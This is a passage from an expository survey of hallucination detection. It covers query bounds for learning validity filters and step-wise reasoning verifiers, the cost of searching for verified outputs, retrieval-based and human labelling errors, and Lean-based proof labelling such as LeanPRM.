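Rittler and Chaudhuri look for cases that need fewer oracle queries. The learner needs none if Q contains the true distribution P, all real data are valid, and the learner picks the generator that gives the data the highest probability. A generator that is invalid a share ε of the time gives valid outputs a total probability of 1 − ε. The ratio of its probability to P's, averaged over real examples, is therefore at most 1 − ε, and for a sample of n independent examples the average ratio is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that the invalid generator fits the sample at least as well as P is also at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. So (ln|Q| + ln(1/δ))/ε real examples suffice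 for validity. This is the same formula as for learning a detector, but it counts real examples instead of oracle labels. The weakness is that it is hard to know whether any family of language models contains the true distribution.

The other case allows a mismatch between Q and the data but assumes that validity follows a simple rule from a class of VC dimension D. The learner fits a generator to the data and asks the oracle to label samples from that generator. It then trains a filter on these labeled samples and the real data, which count as valid without queries, and blocks any output the filter rejects. If every generator that fits the data well produces at least a constant fraction of valid outputs, this takes about D/ε₂ queries, up to a logarithmic factor.

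The constant share of valid outputs matters because a filter's error rate can be much higher among the outputs it releases than among all outputs. Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are valid, and the filter accepts all of them plus invalid outputs that make up 1% of the total. The filter is wrong about only 1% of all outputs, but 1 in 11 of those it releases is invalid. Rittler and Chaudhuri's general bound therefore divides by the generator's minimum share of valid outputs as well as by ε₂.

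Both papers are about generators, and the exponential lower bound does not carry over to detectors. In the hidden-number example, a detector for generator i has to judge only two outputs, 0 and i, and a few labels are enough for both. Hanneke and colleagues note that a classifier, unlike a generator, can be learnable from labels on random examples, without chosen queries. Rittler and Chaudhuri's filter, by contrast, is effectively a hallucination detector, so their query count applies directly. Real data supply its positive examples without queries, but the oracle has to label samples from the generator, because the filter must be accurate on those samples.

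### Verifiers of step-by-step reasoning

When a model solves a problem in steps, the oracle has more to check than a single answer. Balcan and colleagues study verifiers that read a problem and a step-by-step reasoning trace, and judge whether each step follows from what came before. A verifier accepts a trace if it accepts every step, and otherwise reports the first step it rejects.

In their simplest setting, an expert labels random traces with the position of the first faulty step, if there is one. If the first fault is at step 7, the label also confirms that steps 1 to 6 are correct, and the expert need not read past step 7. The bound for a finite class is the one given earlier, so 340 labelled traces suffice for 2²⁰ candidate verifiers at 5%. For infinite classes, the bound is proportional to (D ln T + ln(1/δ))/ε, where T is the maximum length of a trace. Increasing T from 10 steps to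 1,000 only triples the first term.

This guarantee holds only for traces like those in the training data. Balcan and colleagues point out that a reasoner told that step 7 is wrong will naturally change step 7 and try again, and the revised trace comes from a different distribution. Even without that shift, repeated attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept a faulty trace. If it wrongly accepts 5% of faulty traces, independently each time, then a reasoner that submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of having at least one accepted.

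They therefore define a stricter goal that requires the verifier, on most problems, to reject every faulty trace, whatever its source. Labels for this goal come from a "gold standard" reasoner that supplies only correct traces. If each problem has just a few correct traces and the reasoner supplies them all, any step that departs from them counts as faulty. A single correct trace of 10 steps, with 1,000 possible steps at each point, yields 9,990 negative examples without further queries. The bound is again (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, now counted in problems. However, the verifier also rejects sound reasoning that the gold standard reasoner would not have produced.

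The count is much larger when a problem has many correct traces and the learner sees only one of them, chosen at random. The learner can still avoid ever accepting a faulty trace by accepting only traces that every remaining candidate accepts. For this rule to accept all but a share η of the correct traces on most problems, Balcan and colleagues prove a bound proportional to (|H| + ln(1/δ))/(ηε), which grows with the size of the class instead of its logarithm.

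They also prove that this growth is unavoidable in general. The proof uses one problem whose possible traces are split into |H| groups. Each candidate verifier rejects exactly one group, and the faulty traces are those in one hidden group. If the learner has seen at most |H|/4 correct traces, a verifier that accepts half of the correct traces must accept some from at least a third of the groups the learner hasn't seen. The hidden group is equally likely to be any of the unseen groups, so the verifier accepts a faulty trace with probability at least one third. For 2²⁰ candidates, |H|/4 is about 262,000 traces, compared with 340 labels for a verifier that may make a few mistakes.

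The query count is high partly because of the lack of negative examples. In this construction, one labelled faulty trace would identify the hidden group. But if the groups are equal in size, only one random trace in |H| is faulty, so finding one with 95% confidence would take about three million random queries.

Some classes avoid the problem. Suppose there are n possible axioms and one candidate verifier for each subset of allowed axioms, giving 2ⁿ candidates. A learner that allows only the axioms it has seen in correct traces will never accept a faulty trace, and the number of traces it needs grows with n, not 2ⁿ. This works because the class is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two candidates, some candidate in the class accepts exactly the traces they both accept. The learner's cautious rule is therefore always itself a candidate.

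### Allowing a few false acceptances

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Traces can arrive in any order and may depend on the verifier's earlier decisions. The verifier predicts the first faulty step, and the oracle then reveals the right answer. Predicting it too late is a soundness mistake (a false acceptance), and predicting it too early is a completeness mistake (a false rejection). The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes, assuming that some candidate is perfect.

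A verifier that follows the majority of the remaining candidates in H makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For 2²⁰ candidates, that is at most 20 mistakes. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake has to reject whenever any remaining candidate rejects, and each mistake may eliminate only one candidate. In the worst case it makes |H| − 1 mistakes, which is more than a million for 2²⁰ candidates.

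There is a lot of room between these extremes. Balcan and colleagues give the verifier a budget of k soundness mistakes and determine the lowest total it can guarantee. They call this number the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension. It comes from a tree of questions that an adversary could ask. Whatever the verifier answers, the adversary declares the answer wrong and moves to the next question, so long as some candidate agrees with all the labels given so far. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on a verifier that stays within its budget. For a finite class, their general upper bound gives these totals for 2²⁰ candidates:

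| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

Allowing one false acceptance therefore eliminates most of the extra mistakes that perfect soundness requires. For some classes the reduction is even larger. In the class that forces a perfectly sound verifier to make |H| − 1 mistakes, each candidate rejects exactly one trace. A verifier allowed one soundness mistake can accept every trace until it makes that mistake, which identifies the trace to reject.

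These totals count only mistakes, but the oracle reveals a label after every trace, including those the verifier judged correctly, so a long sequence can use far more labels than the totals in the table. To turn mistake bounds into error rates, Balcan and colleagues return to problems drawn from a fixed distribution, while the traces still depend on the interaction between the verifier and a generator. They train a verifier on one set of problems and test the resulting versions on another. The rate of each kind of error is then roughly its mistake bound divided by the number of training problems, ignoring logarithmic factors.

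The resulting verifier can make a weak generator far more reliable. A generator that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step trace correctly about once in a million attempts. With a verifier that checks each step, the generator can retry until a step passes, or answer "I don't know" if too many attempts fail. The verifier's soundness error rate limits the share of faulty traces that the generator releases, while completeness errors mostly lead to more "I don't know" answers.

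The source of the labels matters as well as their number. Balcan and colleagues compare this interactive training with training on records of the generator working with a perfect verifier. They construct a generator that often proposes a particular faulty step after a verifier rejects one of its correct steps. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so its records almost never contain the faulty step, but a learned verifier will sometimes reject one and trigger the faulty step. With m training examples and a class of VC dimension d, a verifier trained on the records must either reject a constant share of correct work or have a soundness error of at least order d/m. Interactive training reduces the soundness error to about 1/m. The example is artificial, but any generator that responds to feedback could cause a similar problem.

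### Searching for one correct output

Sometimes the user wants just one verified answer, such as a program that passes every test, and doesn't need a reliable detector. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) study the cost of finding such an answer. Generating a candidate and giving it a cheap score costs c_rew, and sending one to the oracle costs c_ver. The search ends when the oracle accepts a candidate.

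They compare each search policy with an ideal one that knows how often each score occurs and how likely a candidate with that score is to be correct. The ideal policy queries the oracle only when the chance of success exceeds a break-even value τ, and its expected cost is c_ver/τ. As an invented example, suppose generating a candidate costs 1 and verifying it costs 10. A tenth of the candidates get a high score, and half of those are correct. All candidates with lower scores are wrong. Then τ is 0.25 and the expected cost is 40, because the policy generates 20 candidates and makes two queries on average.

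A real policy does not know which scores indicate success. Dughmi and colleagues prove that it can still come within a constant factor of the ideal if candidates with higher scores are never less likely to be correct. Their algorithm generates candidates in growing batches and sends the highest-scoring ones to the oracle. On average, it takes at most 154 times as much work as the ideal. The constant is large, but the bound holds for every question, however hard.

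Without such an assumption, the number of oracle queries needed depends on the centered star number, s₀, which Dughmi and colleagues use for classes of rules in which each score means either certain success or certain failure. It is the largest m for which some m scores can be paired with m candidate rules so that each rule marks its own score as correct and the other m − 1 as incorrect. For rules that accept every score above a threshold, s₀ is 1, because a rule that accepts a lower score must also accept a higher one. If any single score could be the only correct one, s₀ is the number of possible scores.

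Their lower bound applies to any class that includes the rule "nothing is correct". For every policy that stops only on a verified answer, some case in the class makes its expected cost at least

¼ · min(s₀, c_ver/c_rew)

times the ideal cost. Suppose 100 scores are equally common and only one of them marks correct answers. The ideal policy generates about 100 candidates and verifies one, for a cost of 110 at the prices above. A policy that doesn't know the good score has to try about 50 scores on average, which costs more than 500 in queries alone. The cost ratio appears in the bound because a policy can always verify every candidate it generates, and that limits how much ignorance can cost. When verification costs at least as much as generation, Dughmi and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

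Finding a correct output can take far fewer checks than learning a detector. If exactly one of 10,000 answers is wrong, checking any two will find a correct one, but learning which answer to reject can take 9,999 checks. This advantage disappears if the library needs to find the wrong answer instead, perhaps as a negative training example. The two labels then swap roles, and s₀ rises from 2 to 10,000 because the wrong answer could be any of the 10,000.

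## Retrieval-based verification as a source of labels

Most of the label counts in the proofs rest on the assumption that the correctness oracle is always right. An operator who can't afford thousands of expert labels often checks answers against retrieved documents instead. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, and how much harm they do depends on whether the errors are random or concentrated in particular topics.

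### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a model writes this sentence about an invented engineer: "Marta Quill, born in Leeds in 1931, won the Halden Prize for her work on tidal barriers." The pipeline splits the sentence into claims, searches for evidence on each one, compares the claim with the evidence and assigns a label. It might produce these results:

| Claim | What the search finds | Label | Truth |
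|---|---|---|---|
| Quill was born in Leeds | A local history page naming Leeds | Supported | True |
| Quill was born in 1931 | A page about a namesake born in 1974 | Not supported | True |
| Quill won the Halden Prize | The prize's list of winners | Supported | True |
| The prize was for work on tidal barriers | Nothing | Insufficient information | False |

Errors can occur at every step. When the pipeline splits the sentence into claims, it can lose the connection between two facts. Quill did work on tidal barriers, but she won the prize for a bridge, so if the pipeline had written the last claim as "Quill worked on tidal barriers", it would have extracted a true claim from a false statement. The pipeline can also skip a claim, which then goes unchecked.

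The search can return a page about the wrong person, as it did for the birth year, or a page that contains an error. Even with the right page, the comparison can fail. If a page gives Quill's age as 34 when she received the prize in 1965, she was born in 1930 or 1931, which is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. Different models might disagree on whether to label the claim as supported.

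Combining the claim labels into one label for the whole text amplifies these errors. If each claim's label independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a biography with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Under the faithfulness test, wrongly marking a single claim as unsupported is enough to label a correct biography a hallucination.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) and SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) made this procedure standard for long answers. Both extract small "atomic" claims, retrieve evidence and judge each claim against it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) reports that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which takes several searches and model calls to verify. That is too slow for checking text as a model writes it, but an operator can run the pipeline once to label training data for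 a faster detector.

### When the search finds nothing

How strongly a failed search suggests that a claim is false depends on how often the search finds support for true claims of the same kind. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true and the search never finds support for a false one. If the search finds support for 95% of true claims about famous people, then 83% of the unsupported claims about them are false. If it finds support for only 30% of true claims about obscure people, that figure drops to 26%.

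An operator who needs binary labels has to decide what to do with these claims. Counting them as hallucinations mislabels true statements about obscure subjects, and counting them as correct mislabels false ones. Discarding them avoids both mistakes, but then the detector never trains on those subjects and nobody measures how well it handles them.

### Training probes on labelled entities

Obeso and colleagues count such claims as hallucinations. They label entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, because rewriting a text as separate claims loses track of which words were wrong. An entity keeps its exact position in the text, so they can label every token in it.

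The prompts, meant to elicit long answers with many checkable details, were 2,280 from the existing LongFact set and about ten times as many new ones, covering subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The training data came to about 25,000 answers from five models. About 22,000 were long answers labelled this way, and the rest were short answers to trivia questions, labelled by comparison with known answers.

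The simplest detector is a linear probe that takes activations from near the model's last layer and estimates the probability that each token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. A second version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights. The adapters can change what the model writes, but a penalty on such changes kept them small with little loss of accuracy.

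The table gives AUROCs for answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The baselines are token entropy, token perplexity and a version of semantic entropy that samples ten continuations starting just before each entity.

| Test set | Source of test labels | Best baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Claude with web search | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical) | Claude with web search | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
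| TriviaQA (short answers) | Known answers | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Known answers | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The MATH result is the best evidence that the probes learned more than Claude's labelling habits. The probes were not trained on mathematical data, and the test labels did not depend on a web search. The TriviaQA result is weaker evidence because the training data included similar questions, and the test kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The probes' advantage over the baselines is also smaller on these two tests. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe did slightly worse than the best baseline on both, although the LoRA probe still did better.

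Probes transferred well between models. A LoRA probe trained on one model's answers typically had an AUROC on another model's answers within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the original model's. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own, so operators can reuse one set of expensive labels for several models. Transfer between short and long answers was less even. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of short-answer probes on short answers, but probes trained only on short answers fell about 0.10 behind long-answer probes on long answers. An operator therefore can't replace labelled long answers with trivia questions, which are cheaper to label.

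The LoRA probe made many errors despite its high AUROC. On LongFact, it caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, and the researchers stopped it whenever a token's score passed 0.5. This reduced wrong answers from about 549 to 95 per 1,000 questions, but it also reduced correct answers from about 212 to 96.

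### Checks on the entity labels

Obeso and colleagues asked a person to check 50 randomly chosen entities by web search without seeing Claude's labels. The person's labels matched Claude's on 42 of them (84%), but the sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 71% to 92%. Both Claude and the person used web search, so a fact that is missing online could mislead them in the same way.

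In a larger test, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors into 100 texts, then ran the labelling pipeline on them. The pipeline caught 729 of the errors (80.6%). It missed the other 175 because Claude never selected them for checking; it correctly labelled every altered entity that Claude did select. It also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities it examined. The researchers caution that real hallucinations are probably harder to verify than altered Wikipedia text.

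Missed errors and false flags affect the probe differently. In training, tokens outside the selected entities count as not hallucinated but carry a tenth of the weight of entity tokens, which limits the harm from a missed error. In testing, only selected entities receive a score, so an error that Claude skipped can't lower the AUROC. False flags carry full weight in both training and testing. They are more likely for little-known facts because Claude is instructed to be cautious about "highly specific or obscure claims" and to use the label "insufficient information" when it can't confirm one.

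The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 test answers. The measured AUROCs rose by only about 0.01, so the choice between these two models made little difference. However, both come from the same company and rely on web search, so they may well miss the same facts.

### Other detectors trained on automatic labels

Several later detectors train on labels of this kind, with fewer checks. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained a small neural network on the entity labels that Obeso and colleagues released. On LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B, they report an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for their linear probe. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.838 on the same model's LongFact answers, so the two evaluations probably differ. Liang and Wang's accuracy figures also match their AUROCs to four decimal places,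 which is unlikely for two different measures. Even if the improvement is real, it may come partly from the more flexible probe better predicting Claude's labeling mistakes.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used a supplied passage as evidence, so it needed no search. Llama-2-7B answered questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. One automatic label counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or closely resembled one. This would accept "It was not Paris" when the answer is Paris. The main label came from another model, Mistral-7B, which judged whether the passage fully supported the answer. The best probe, trained on about 10,500 examples, had an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 test answers.

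The researchers did not compare these labels with human ones, and one of their baselines gives some reason to doubt them. One automatic label is based on similarity to the reference answers, but on the same test that similarity predicted the test labels worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.41. Questions without an answer may explain the low score, because a model that rightly declines to answer has no reference answer to resemble.

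Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, built a detector for models that route each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Its inputs include measures of this routing. Each model answered two years of questions about current events, with and without reference evidence, and another model, GLM-5.1, labelled the answers by checking them against that evidence. Across five test sets, the best version of the detector had an average AUROC of 0.91 on answers from Gemma 4 and 0.88 on answers from the smaller OLMoE.

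GLM-5.1 also labelled the test answers, and one of its labels shows the problem with treating "unsupported" as "false". A question asked who had been named Director of the Year at a film festival. Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but GLM-5.1 called this a hallucination because the evidence mentioned only "the 'Barbie' director". That label is defensible under a strict faithfulness test but wrong under the factual test. The instructions to GLM-5.1 defined one label as "hallucinated/unsupported" and the other as "grounded/correct", so a correct but unsupported answer fits both. Fonseca and colleagues compared some labels with human judgements, but they describe that check as small.

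Another weakness of the OLMoE results is that on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, GLM-5.1 labelled 381 of OLMoE's 400 answers as hallucinated, so the AUROC compares them with only 19 others. Perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model, scored 0.051. With its sign reversed, it would have scored 0.949, higher than any detector in the comparison. Something simple, perhaps the form of the answers, seems to separate the 19 from the rest, so a high AUROC on this set is weak evidence that a detector recognises falsehood.

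### When people re-examine human labels

Human labels contain mistakes too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, in which experts had judged whether each summary was faithful to its article. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported content in the same summaries. Two people reviewed each case where the two models and the original label did not all agree.

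Both models' labels matched the original label for 82.6% of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 84.8% of the 1,600 in SummEval. The reviewers examined all 41 of the remaining cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models' labels differed from the original, the reviewers chose the models' label in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. Across all the cases they examined, they changed 22 of the 41 original labels in QAGS-C and 78 of the 100 in SummEval, mostly from "consistent" to "hallucinated".

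The review favoured the models in several ways. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations and the words each model had marked before they decided. They disagreed with each other on 12% of the disputed cases in QAGS-C and 17% in SummEval. Cases they could not settle by discussion went to a vote among five labels, two of which came from the models. A model could thus influence the label later used to measure its own accuracy. Nobody re-examined the cases where both models agreed with the original label, so mistakes that all three shared remained.

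These results give good reason to doubt the original labels, but much less reason to trust the models. If the revised QAGS-C labels are right, a detector that matched them perfectly would have only 91% accuracy against the originals, so a gap of two or three percentage points between good detectors on that benchmark would mean little. A fairer review would hide the source of each judgement and include some cases on which everyone had agreed. It would also set the definition of a hallucination in advance, since Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers used their own.

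### What random errors do

The easiest mistakes to analyse are random flips. Suppose the oracle labels 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct and 300 incorrect, and gives the wrong label 10% of the time, whatever the answer. It labels 660 answers as correct, including 30 that are incorrect, and 340 as incorrect, including 70 that are correct. A perfect detector accepts exactly the 700 correct answers, but measured against these labels it appears to accept 70 of 340 incorrect answers, a false acceptance rate of 21%.

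Its AUROC also appears too low. Let c be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and h the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. If, among answers with the same true status, the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, a detector with a true AUROC of A will appear to have an AUROC of

½ + (c + h − 1)(A − ½).

Here c is 0.955 and h is 0.794, so the perfect detector appears to score 0.87. The effect is much worse when incorrect answers are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are incorrect, the same flip rate produces 116 "incorrect" labels, of which only 18 are right, and the perfect detector appears to score 0.58. Apart from sampling error, the better of two detectors still scores higher as long as c + h exceeds 1.

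Random flips do similar damage in training. If 10% of labels are flipped, an answer with a 95% chance of being correct has an 86% chance of being labelled "correct". Given enough data, a detector trained on these labels would still rank answers in the right order, but its scores would be too close to 50%. An operator who knows the flip rates can use them to correct an estimated error rate, as the section on thresholds explains. With little data, a flexible probe may memorise the wrong labels.

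More labels can compensate for random flips. As a rule of thumb from learning theory, flips at rate ρ multiply the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2ρ)². If the person who checked the 50 entities was always right and Claude's mistakes were random, ρ would be 16% and one expert label would be worth about 2.2 retrieval labels. Retrieval would then be cheaper if each of its labels cost less than about 46% as much as an expert's. But at the two ends of the interval for agreement, 92% and 71%, an expert label would be worth about 1.4 or 5.7 retrieval labels, so a check of 50 entities is too small to establish which method is cheaper. Obeso and colleagues call their automatic labelling expensive, but they also say their human sample was small because manual checking took so long.

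### When the detector learns the retriever's blind spot

More labels do not help if the retriever always fails on the same topics. Suppose 800 of 1,000 claims are about well-documented people, and 640 of those are true. The other 200 are about obscure people, and 100 of those are true. The retriever labels the first group perfectly but finds nothing about the obscure people, so it labels all 200 claims about them as hallucinated.

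Suppose one detector recognises every false claim. A second does the same for well-documented people, but has learned from the labels to reject every claim about obscure ones.

| Detector | AUROC on the retriever's labels | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every false claim | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Also rejects every claim about obscure people | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The retriever's labels rank the worse detector first, and a larger test set labelled in the same way would only make that ranking look more certain. The overall figures also don't show how uneven the harm is. The worse detector rejects 100 of the 740 true claims (14%), including every true claim about an obscure person. In the hospital library, such a detector might reject correct answers about rarely used medicines.

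The entity probes may have learned something like this. If false flags fell at random on 15.8% of the correct entities, they would limit the measured AUROC of even a perfect detector. By the formula for random mistakes, that limit would reach the LoRA probe's LongFact score of 0.905 only if about 40% of the labelled entities were false. If fewer were false and the false-flag rate from the Wikipedia test also held on LongFact, the probe must have predicted some of the false flags as well as the real errors. This is plausible because a model's activations may reveal that a subject is obscure.

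Expert checks can expose such a blind spot, especially if they target claims for which the search found nothing. In the invented example, 50 random checks would include about 10 claims about obscure people. If the expert instead checked 50 of the claims without evidence, about 25 would be true, and the operator would know not to treat "insufficient information" as "false" in training.

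## Formal proof checkers as a source of labels

Retrieval labels are least reliable where documents are missing. A proof checker needs no documents, because it tests only whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. Lean, the most widely used checker in the work below, reads theorems in its own language, such as this one:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := ha.add hb
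```

The first line assumes that a and b are even natural numbers. The second states that their sum is even and proves it with a fact from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. When Lean accepts the theorem, a small trusted program called the kernel has checked every inference in the proof. This shows that the conclusion follows from Lean's axioms and the two assumptions, but not that any particular number is even. If the assumptions contradict each other, for instance by making a both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Lean will also compile a file with `sorry` in place of a proof, giving only a warning, so an automatic labeller has to check for that word.

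### What a rejection establishes

Lean rejects the proof if the author forgets `hb`, misspells a name, or calls an automatic search that exceeds the time limit. The theorem is true in all three cases, so a rejection shows only that this attempt failed.

A claim is certified false when somebody proves its negation. For example, "The sum of two odd numbers is always odd" is false because 1 + 1 = 2, and Lean will accept a proof of the negation that uses this example. If Lean's axioms are consistent, no proof of the original claim can exist. If nobody finds a proof of a claim or of its negation, the claim has no label.

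For simple enough logic, an automatic solver can prove whether a step is valid or invalid. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver called Z3 to check single steps of an argument. In one example, the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and a faulty step derives C from B and "A implies B". Z3 proves the step invalid by finding a case where those two premises hold but C fails, namely when B is true and C is false. C still follows from the full set of premises, but the step cited "A implies B" when it needed "B implies C". The label therefore records whether the inference is valid, and a step labeled invalid can still have a true conclusion.

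### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Most text that needs checking is in ordinary language. Autoformalization is the machine translation of such text into a formal language such as Lean. Its central risk is that the translation changes the meaning, so that Lean correctly verifies a different statement from the one in the original text.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, which states that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, attains its maximum. A faithful translation requires one point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". Choosing x = y proves this version, whether or not f attains a maximum.

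The swapped version is just as easy to prove when the original claim is false. On the interval without its endpoints, the function f(x) = x has no maximum, because for every number below 1 there is a larger number that is also below 1. Lean would still accept the swapped version, so the false claim would get the label "correct".

Translation errors can also make a true claim false. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, a Lean translation of the claim that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Closure under inverses normally implies that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but lacks the identity. A prover could prove the negation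 of the Lean version, and the true claim would be labeled false. The error is hard to spot, and three human reviewers graded the translation's faithfulness at 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

### How often translations are unfaithful

Zhang and colleagues measured such errors on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each graded it at least 9 out of 10. In a separate check, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

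Their main translator was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and revise its work using Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled, and the two judges accepted 131 of them. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed 54 as mistranslations. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled did not match the textbook's meaning.

With Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 produced more translations that the judges accepted, but also more that compiled and that the judges rejected. Without tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127 and rejected 76. A model can often remove a compiler error by changing what the statement means.

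The same kind of repair is more damaging in proofs, because it can erase the error that a label should record. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that translates undergraduates' written proofs into Lean and explains the result in ordinary language. They want the translation to keep any mistakes, because if the tool silently repaired a flawed argument, students would find it harder to tell whether it had checked their own reasoning. Such a repair could also cause a flawed proof to be labelled correct in a hallucination detector's training data.

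Newer models seem to translate much better. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and their translations compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review classified only 4 of the 54 as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, which included some of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The two tested models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

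An automatic check on faithfulness becomes less useful as translation improves. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. When 30% of translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. When 1% are unfaithful, only 8% are correct, so discarding every rejected translation would mostly remove faithful ones. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a more detailed check, in which a model separately grades aspects of a Lean statement such as its mathematical objects, the direction of its implications, and the roles of its assumptions and conclusions. A swapped quantifier should at least lower one specific grade, although the grader is still a language model.

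### How LeanPRM labels proofs

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 17,800 theorems that public collections already state in Lean. PRM stands for process reward model, a detector that scores each step of a solution. For each theorem, a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with a tactic, the Lean command that carries it out, so no finished proof has to be translated.

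The model gets one attempt, without any output from Lean, because the researchers want to keep its mistakes. With error messages, it would fix the mistakes or stop trying. The researchers never ask for a wrong proof, so every error comes from an attempt at a correct one. Many of the theorems are hard enough that these attempts often fail.

Lean then tries to compile the proof. If it compiles, a second model call checks that the sentences match the tactics, and every step gets the label "correct". If compilation fails, the second model uses Lean's error message to classify the error as mathematical or only in the formal code. It may try once to patch a syntax error, and the patch counts only if the proof then compiles. For a mathematical error, the steps before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get "incorrect". The second model can also discard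 a proof, for instance if the theorem is badly posed or the prose and code don't match.

Lean therefore checks whether a tactic works, but a language model judges whether its failure counts as a mathematical error. To check those judgments, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 100 proofs, without their labels, to Claude Opus 5, which returned a usable answer for 99. It disputed the label on only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

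Many of the disputed failures had formal causes, such as an automatic tactic that could not finish a routine calculation. The researchers removed the roughly 36% of incorrect proofs whose first failure fell into one of four such categories, but this did not solve the problem. In the two largest remaining categories, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be correct and justified. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these were sound steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons.

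The positive labels thus look very reliable, though a text search found one training proof labelled correct that contained `sorry`. The negative labels contain many errors, which occur on steps that are hard to write in Lean rather than at random. A detector may therefore learn to reject such steps, much as it can learn a retriever's systematic errors.

The final collection has 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 labelled steps. Three quarters of the proofs from NuminaMath, one of its two main sources, are incorrect, compared with 6% of those from Lean-Workbook, the other. A detector could therefore judge 84% of these proofs correctly by recognising only their source. To prevent this, the researchers repeat whichever kind of proof, correct or incorrect, is rarer within each source during training until the two kinds are equally common.

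### The training reward

The detector itself, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues call a verifier, never sees Lean code. It reads the theorem and the sentences, writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Training uses reinforcement learning. For each proof the verifier produces eight responses, and an update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

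r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the verdict on the proof is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof that contains an error, R_step = R_c × R_i, where R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof without errors, R_step is 1 if the verifier labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

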